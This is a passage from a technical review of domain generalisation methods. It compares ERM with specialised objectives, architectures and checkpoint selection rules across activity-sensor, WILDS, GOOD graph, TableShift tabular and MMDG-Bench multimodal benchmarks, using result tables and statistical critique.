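The only single change that significantly improves average accuracy on unseen datasets is architectural. An ordinary convolutional layer applies the same filter to every input. Dynamic Domain Generalization (DDG) instead mixes several learned filters $W_k$ in proportions $a_k$ that depend on the input $x$:

$$W(x)=\sum_k a_k(x)\,W_k$$

A recording from an unfamiliar phone can therefore get a filter of its own, without any further training. DDG adds 1.4 points on average across datasets, but the gain varies greatly between backbones:

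| Backbone | ERM, raw readings | ERM with DDG | Winning combination | ERM on frequencies, from DAGHAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-PFF | 68.2% | 68.7% | 70.2% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-SE-5 | 70.8% | 69.5% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| TS2Vec | 68.7% | 69.6% | 71.6% | – |
| IMU-Transformer | 63.0% | 68.6% | 72.5% | 72.9% |

Adding DDG improves IMU-Transformer by 5.7 points and the other three backbones by almost nothing on average. IMU-Transformer is the weakest backbone without DDG, and adding DDG only brings it level with the others. DDG may therefore be correcting a weakness in that network, especially since Napoli and Borin insert DDG only in the layer that first processes the sensor readings.

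The last column comes from Napoli and colleagues' earlier tests on the same six datasets. On two of the three backbones for which both studies have results, ERM on frequencies scores higher than the winning combination on raw readings. The comparison is not exact, because the earlier study tested on fewer people and trained its networks differently, and its scores for ERM on raw readings were 3 to 11 points lower. Even so, using frequencies is a much simpler change than combining a new objective, architecture and pretraining method, and a fair comparison would include it.

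### Are the best combinations really better?

Combining methods gives the largest gains. Across datasets, ERM++ with DDG averages 70.5%, 2.9 points above plain ERM. Across positions, ERM++ with DDG and LFR, another pretraining method, reaches 52.5%, a gain of 4.9 points. Napoli and Borin find both gains significant.

Hyperparameters and checkpoints within each combination were chosen by training-domain validation, but the 260 combinations were ranked by their accuracy in the test domains, so the winner was chosen by oracle selection. If all 260 were equally good and their averages varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest average would be about 1.4 points above the true value. With a standard deviation of one point, chance could add 2.8 points, nearly the whole gain across datasets.

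The real effect of chance is probably smaller, because each average covers four backbones, several test domains and three seeds. ERM++ with DDG also ranks in the top ten in both tests with all five initialisations. Its average gain over the five is 2.3 points across datasets and 4.3 across positions, so its success does not depend on one lucky initialisation. However, Napoli and Borin picked out this pair by its test scores, and both tests include the same thigh and waist recordings, so the gains may still be somewhat inflated.

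The gain across datasets also comes mostly from one backbone. IMU-Transformer improves by more than nine points with ERM++ and DDG, contributing about 2.3 points of the 2.9-point average gain. The other three backbones improve by less than a point on average. Only 49 combinations beat plain ERM across datasets, so a combination picked at random would probably do worse than ERM.

Across positions, 229 combinations beat the ERM baseline. Choosing the winner cannot explain such a large majority, but part of it could be due to the baseline being low, either by chance or because ERM had so few settings.

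Someone without test labels should expect less than the headline gain on a new position. Napoli and Borin also report average gains for the ten leading combinations for each backbone under training-domain validation. Combinations that differ from plain ERM in all three components gain 2.3 points across datasets and 2.0 across positions, while those that differ in only two gain slightly more, at 2.5 and 2.1 points.

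### The checkpoints that validation misses

Napoli and Borin evaluated each network every 100 steps up to 10,000. For the same leading combinations, they then replaced the checkpoint chosen by validation with the one that did best in the test domain:

| Test | Gain with validation | Gain with oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen dataset | 2.31 points | 4.31 points | About 53% |
| Unseen position | 2.00 points | 7.61 points | About 26% |

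Validation tends to select later checkpoints than the oracle. For TS2Vec, the average selected checkpoint is step 4,700 with validation and step 3,500 with the oracle. Networks therefore often keep improving on the training domains after they start getting worse on the test domain.

The oracle figures are an upper limit, not a realistic target. This oracle selects from 100 checkpoints using the same test data that determine the score, so chance fluctuations raise its results more than those of DomainBed's stricter oracle. Plain ERM might also improve with an oracle checkpoint, in which case part of the 7.61-point advantage would not be due to the new combinations.

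HAROOD's oracle selection improves accuracy by a smaller amount, nearly two points, and also evaluates models on the data used to select them. Its ordinary validation may be less reliable than Napoli and Borin's. Lu and colleagues don't say whether their 80/20 split of the training domains keeps each person's data on one side, and many of their windows overlap by half. If the split is random, nearly every validation window shares readings with a training window.

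### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies find that the best method depends on the backbone and the kind of shift, and neither finds an objective that improves on ERM when the sensor moves to a new position. They disagree about how much specialised objectives help with other shifts. Lu and colleagues rank ten methods above ERM with the CNN and recommend CORAL and Fish as generally safe choices, but Napoli and Borin find no significant advantage for either of those two.

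The designs explain some of this difference:

| | Lu and colleagues | Napoli and Borin |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 88,320 | 410,400 |
| Backbones | 2 | 4 |
| Settings for ERM | 20 | 2 |
| Settings for most other objectives | 20 | Up to 10 |
| Main comparison | Sum of ranks | Accuracy, with significance tests |

A method can gain several places in a sum of ranks by beating ERM by half a point on many tasks, even if none of those differences is statistically significant. The studies also test different kinds of shift. Six of HAROOD's eleven tasks hold out people from a dataset that is also used in training, whereas Napoli and Borin always hold out a whole dataset or position. Both results could be right if aligning domains helps with new people but not with new devices or positions.

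The studies disagree most clearly about ERM++. In HAROOD, it does best with the CNN and badly with the transformer. In Napoli and Borin's tests on unseen datasets, it adds 2.3 points to IMU-Transformer and almost nothing to CNN-PFF. Knowing that a backbone is a transformer is therefore not enough to predict whether ERM++ will help.

### What a new method's own paper reports

Papers that introduce a method usually report a clearer winner. *Deconfounding Causal Inference through Two-Branch Framework with Early-Forking* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network with two branches, one for features of the activity and one for features of the person or device. A penalty discourages the branches from carrying the same information, and only the activity branch makes predictions.

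Their method comes first on average in every setting they test. When the domains are people, it averages 84.9% over DSADS, USC-HAD and PAMAP2, compared with 75.7% for ERM. On DSADS alone, it reaches 93.9%, compared with 80.3% for ERM. It also comes first with all four backbones they try on DSADS, and DIVERSIFY and Mixup take second and third place each time. HAROOD's rankings change far more between backbones.

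The two studies can be compared directly on DSADS because they divide its eight people into the same four groups. Their F1 scores for the older methods are close, at 79.4 and 80.1 for ERM and 84.6 and 84.3 for CORAL. Weak baselines therefore do not explain the new method's F1 score of 93.2, which is about nine points above the best CNN result in HAROOD's table. Xiong and colleagues' own controls also support the new method, since accuracy falls from 93.9% to 84.7% without its two added loss terms.

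Two studies rank ERM differently on new sensor positions, although they use the same five positions from the same dataset. Xiong and colleagues report 39.1% for their own method and 30.6% for ERM, which ranks eighth of ten, between 2.7 and 5.4 points behind Mixup, RSC and ANDMask. In HAROOD, ERM ranks first of sixteen, ahead of all three. The amount of tuning could explain the difference. Xiong and colleagues used a batch size of 32 and an initial learning rate of 0.01 or 0.001 for every method, whereas HAROOD searched 20 settings for ERM.

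They also plot how accuracy in a test domain changes with the weights of their two added losses. If they used those plots to choose the weights, their method benefited from oracle selection. HAROOD does not include the method, so nobody has yet tested its lead under a shared search. LAG and DDLearn both did worse relative to other methods when Lu and colleagues tested them under such a search.

Other new methods are even harder to rank. *ERIS* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 75.5% for its method over four sensor datasets, higher than the seventeen other methods it tests. Those seventeen do not include ERM, so the result does not show how much the method improves on ordinary training.

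## Does the result hold for text, graphs, tables and combined inputs?

ERM remains hard to beat on text, molecules and tables. The main exception is models that combine inputs such as video and sound, where two specialised methods beat ERM in every clean test with the benchmark's standard networks. One of the two does worse than ERM when the network changes.

### Real shifts in WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose domains arise in ordinary use, such as hospitals, countries and scientific experiments. Many have far more domains than the three to six in a DomainBed dataset. For instance, the wildlife photographs come from 323 camera traps and the computer code from 8,421 repositories.

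Unlike DomainBed, WILDS has fixed splits. For example, its satellite images are split by date, with those from before 2013 used for training, 2013 to 2015 for validation, and 2016 onwards for testing. Koh and colleagues chose hyperparameters and stopping points using validation data that differ from the training data in much the same way as the test data do. This rule doesn't use test-domain data, but it requires extra labelled domains, which a practitioner might prefer to use for training.

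Replacing some of the older satellite images with images from the test years raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. The same kind of network could therefore do much better on those images, so much of the loss came from the shift rather than from harder test data.

| Task | Measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | Average accuracy | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
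| Land use in later satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Lab results for molecules with new structures | Average precision | 27.2% | 17.9% | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| Toxicity of online comments | Accuracy on the worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

The tissue scores have standard deviations of 6 to 8 points between repeats, so the small gap between ERM and GroupDRO there is weak evidence that either method is better. On the molecule data, the standard deviations are below one point and ERM's lead is clear.

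The comments are the only dataset on which all three alternatives win, but they do not test domain generalisation. They are grouped by the identities they mention, such as Christian or Black people, and every group also appears in training. This suits GroupDRO, which gains by giving rare groups more weight. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to their code, which samples the rare groups more often, rather than to the penalties.

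The alternatives to ERM also fail to beat it on text from unseen domains. On product reviews by new users, Koh and colleagues report that accuracy is above 53.8% for nine in ten users with ERM, and above 52.4% to 53.3% with the alternatives. Excluding the comments, the alternatives beat ERM in only one of 25 comparisons, when CORAL scored 32.8 to ERM's 31.0 on the camera traps.

### Graphs with two kinds of shift

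A graph is a set of nodes with links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Its domain can be a property of the whole graph, such as its size. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of eleven graph datasets, one of which consists of sentences converted into grammar trees. According to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024), these trees have 1 to 7 nodes for training, 8 to 14 for validation and 15 to 56 for testing.

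Gui and colleagues chose domains in 17 ways across the datasets and built two shifted tests from each, 34 in all. The covariate version tests on graphs from new domains, such as graphs of longer sentences. The concept version changes the link between domain and label from training to test. They cannot edit a real molecule to change this link, so they select which molecules go into each split. For example, molecules of a given size might be mostly inactive in the training data and mostly active in the test data.

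*Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) objects that these pure shifts work properly only on synthetic graphs or with artificial features added. Gui and colleagues accept that their concept splits also change the inputs somewhat. As evidence, results on the concept splits are therefore closer to those from the planted shifts in intensive-care records than to results on natural shifts.

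The comparison covers ERM and nine other methods, four of them designed for graphs. For each test, Gui and colleagues tried three to eight values of each method's own settings and selected on validation data with a shift of its own, as in WILDS. They fixed the learning rate for nearly all methods, so ERM had nothing to tune. These are some of the scores, where higher is better:

| Test | Shift | ERM | Best alternative |
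|---|---|---|---|
| Small patterns attached to a new type of graph | Covariate | 68.7 | 71.5 (VREx) |
| Molecules with new structures, activity against HIV | Covariate | 69.6 | 70.8 (VREx) |
| Longer sentences, sentiment | Covariate | 81.3 | 81.4 (GroupDRO) |
| Sentences, changed link with length | Concept | 72.4 | 77.5 (IRM) |
| Molecules, changed link with size, activity against HIV | Concept | 63.3 | 72.6 (DIR) |

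ERM has the best score on only one of the 34 tests. If all the methods were equally good and the tests independent, it would win about four on average, and one or none about 7% of the time. The alternatives also had the advantage of a search. GroupDRO wins eight tests and VREx seven, but four of GroupDRO's wins and three of VREx's are by less than 0.2 points over ERM. VREx scores higher than ERM on 21 tests, lower on ten and the same on three.

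DIR wins by much more on the HIV molecules. It tries to identify the part of a graph that causes the label, and trains on versions in which the rest varies. But when the molecules differ only in size, with no planted link, it scores 57.1, below ERM's 59.9. It also scores 22.7 to ERM's 42.9 on digits converted to graphs, where the planted link between colour and label is one of the concept shifts it was meant to handle.

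The selection rule matters even more here. On the HIV molecules with the changed link to size, ERM's AUROC (multiplied by 100) is 44.8 when Gui and colleagues select models using data like the training set, which is below the chance level of 50. Selecting with shifted validation data raises it by 18.5 points to 63.3. That gain is larger than DIR's further lead of 9.3 points over ERM.

Graph Mixup wins six of the fourteen tests that involve classifying single nodes, such as papers in a citation network. However, it uses a modified neural network in these tests, while the other methods share a standard one, so its apparent advantage could come from the network rather than the blending.

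GOOD and WILDS also give very different results on what appear to be the same 437,929 molecules. Both test how well methods predict 128 laboratory results for molecules with new structures. CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO score 5 to 12 points below ERM in WILDS, but all four methods score between 16.9 and 17.0 in GOOD. The splits and training settings differ, but the definition of a domain may matter most. WILDS treats each basic structure as a domain, which gives more than 40,000 training domains, many with few molecules to compare. GOOD groups similar structures into larger domains.

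### Tables, where the usual baseline is a set of trees

Standard methods for tabular data, such as survey answers or hospital records, include XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which add together the predictions of many small decision trees. Specialised domain generalisation methods normally train neural networks, so comparing the two changes the type of model as well as the training objective.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Ten of the tasks have more than one training domain, which methods such as IRM, VREx, CORAL, MMD, DANN and Mixup require. Gardner and colleagues gave each method 100 trials, five times as many as in DomainBed, and selected models by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains.

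No method consistently beat the tree-based baselines. The robust methods often had a smaller performance gap between training and unseen domains, but mainly because they did worse on the training domains. If one model scores 85% in the training domains and 80% in the unseen domain, and another scores 82% and 80%, the second has a smaller gap but does no better in the unseen domain. Reporting only the gap can therefore make a method look better than it is.

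Across tasks and models, accuracy in familiar domains and accuracy in unseen domains had a correlation of 0.81. The same pattern makes ERM hard to beat on many image datasets. The gap between the two accuracies depended strongly on how much the proportions of the two labels changed. The four tasks with the largest changes also had the four largest gaps for the tree-based baseline, from 11 points for predicting college completion rates to 34 points for predicting whether a pupil at a new school answers a question correctly.

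A change in label proportions can lower accuracy even if the model handles each class as well as before. A model that is right on 90% of positive cases and 60% of negative ones has an accuracy of $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.6=84\%$ when 80% of cases are positive, but $0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.6=72\%$ when 40% are. Aligning features across domains does not correct this. Methods designed for label shift did not remove the gaps either, and often lowered accuracy in both familiar and unseen domains.

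*Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the form of the model may matter more than a robust objective. It proposes a model that adds up smooth curves, each depending on one feature or a pair of features. For test data, the researchers removed a connected region from the middle of each of 40 regression datasets, using a search procedure to make the regions progressively harder to predict. The proposed model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on these regions (p = 0.006). A smooth curve can continue sensibly across a gap in the data, whereas a tree extends a constant value from the edge.

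Both models use ordinary training on a single pool of data, so the study does not test whether any domain generalisation method beats ERM. The significance test also concerns the size of the drop, and Gardner and colleagues showed that the size of a drop can be misleading without the scores themselves.

### Combining video, sound and other inputs

A model that receives both video and sound might cope better with a new domain, because one input can help when the other changes, but it can also learn to depend on the wrong input. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* introduces MMDG-Bench, which compares ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets.

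EPIC-Kitchens has clips of eight actions in three kitchens, and HAC has seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. For both, the researchers tried all four combinations of video, sound and optical flow, which records the motion between frames. HUST Motor pairs vibration with sound for diagnosing faults at four motor speeds. The last three datasets, two in English and one in Chinese, combine video, sound and text for judging a speaker's sentiment.

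All methods on a dataset used the same splits, networks, optimiser and training budget. The researchers tried each method's default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose the best settings using data from the training domains. They then retrained each method at its best settings with two more seeds. Unlike DomainBed's error bars, theirs do not include variation from the random search.

They argue that a short search handicaps every method equally, but the published search ranges include none for ERM. With the optimiser and batch size fixed, ERM seems to have been run with one setting, while the other methods were tuned over eleven. This makes ERM's good results more impressive and the large gains over it less certain.

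| Dataset and inputs | ERM | Best method | Lead | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 5.1 | 71.1% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, all three | 63.0% | 68.1% (SimMMDG) | 5.1 | 74.5% |
| HAC, video and flow | 68.1% | 71.3% (MOOSA) | 3.2 | 92.0% |
| HAC, all three | 67.9% | 71.4% (CMRF) | 3.5 | 91.7% |
| HUST Motor | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 8.3 | 99.9% |
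| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 1.0 | 75.2% |

The paper calls the gains marginal, which fits the sentiment data but not the kitchen data. There, MBCD, which combines knowledge from the separate inputs and randomly drops some of them during training, closes almost half the gap between ERM and a model trained on the test kitchen. MBCD's ranking carries over poorly to the motor data, where it comes last, 0.8 points behind ERM.

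No method comes first everywhere, but MOOSA and CMRF have higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of data and inputs, whether they are trained on several domains or only one. With several training domains, the average gain is 3.5 points for MOOSA and 2.8 for CMRF. These tests are not independent because they share data, but no specialised method in WILDS or GOOD has as good a record.

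MOOSA adds tasks such as predicting one input's features from another's. CMRF steers training towards flat regions of the loss, much as SWAD does for images, and transfers knowledge from the combined inputs to each separate one. Neither method depends on comparing the training domains. JAT, which uses adversarial training to make features similar across domains, also beats ERM in the ten main combinations, but usually by less than MOOSA does.

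These gains depend on the network. When the researchers replaced the convolutional networks for video and sound with transformers, the best method led ERM by only 0.7 points on the kitchens and 1.5 on HAC. MOOSA fell about a point behind ERM on both. They did not test CMRF with transformers. The improvements reported in earlier papers therefore partly hold under a shared protocol, but they may not hold with a different backbone.

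Training on more domains helped more than any specialised method. On the kitchen data with video and sound, ERM averages 51.3% when trained on one kitchen and 59.8% when trained on two, a gain of 8.5 points. The best specialised method adds 5.1 points. On the motor data, training on three speeds instead of one adds 27 points, compared with 8.3 for the best method. The extra domains also bring more examples, so not all of the gain comes from variety.

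Pretraining can matter even more. Without any training on HAC, the largest CLIP model tested scores 91.1%, about 20 points higher than the best trained method with video and sound. On the kitchen data, the best pretrained model reaches only 39.7%, far below ERM. As on DomainBed's image datasets, web-scale pretraining helps most when the domains differ in visual style.

### When an input is corrupted or missing

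The researchers then damaged the HAC test clips by blurring the video or adding wind noise to the sound. These are the average accuracies of models trained on clean video and sound:

| Method | Clean | Wind noise | Blurred video | No sound | No video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9% | 68.2% | 60.1% | 67.1% | 28.5% |
| CMRF | 69.4% | 65.1% | 59.4% | 66.2% | – |
| SimMMDG | 70.8% | 70.9% | 58.0% | 70.5% | 29.2% |

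CMRF loses its advantage over ERM in all three tests with damaged inputs for which the table gives its score. SimMMDG, which separates information shared across the inputs from information specific to each, performs well with damaged sound but loses 12.8 points when the video is blurred. MOOSA scores highest on blurred video, at 62.2%, which keeps its lead over ERM at about two points.

Removing the video lowers every method's accuracy by 36 to 44 points. This may be because the sound contains too little information, rather than because the methods fail to combine the inputs. A network trained on sound alone, with a stronger audio encoder, also scores only 28.5%. Randomly hiding one input during training raised ERM's accuracy without video to 32.7% and barely changed its accuracy with both inputs.

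The same test gives different results on other data. When methods are trained at one motor speed and tested at another, adding random noise to the signals leaves every method with an accuracy between 16.6% and 27.6%, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six conditions. In sentiment analysis from English to Chinese, removing the text raises ERM's accuracy from 62.8% to 65.9%. The text evidently misleads the model in the new language, while facial expressions and tone of voice carry over better. A method that does well on clean data may therefore still depend on whichever input is the first to fail.

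### How the benchmarks compare

| Benchmark | Data | Tuning rule | Does any method consistently beat ERM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Images | 20 random settings, with three selection rules compared | No; CORAL has the highest average |
| WILDS | Images, molecules, text and code | Separate validation data, usually from other domains | No; all three alternatives win only on the toxic comments |
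| GOOD | Graphs | 3 to 8 values of a method's own settings, selected on shifted data | No; VREx and GroupDRO win most often, many times by tiny margins |
| TableShift | Tables | 100 trials, selected on training domains | No method consistently beats ordinary tree models |
| MMDG-Bench | Video, sound, motion, vibration and text | Default and 10 random settings, selected on training domains | MOOSA and CMRF do on clean data with the standard networks; MOOSA does not with transformers |
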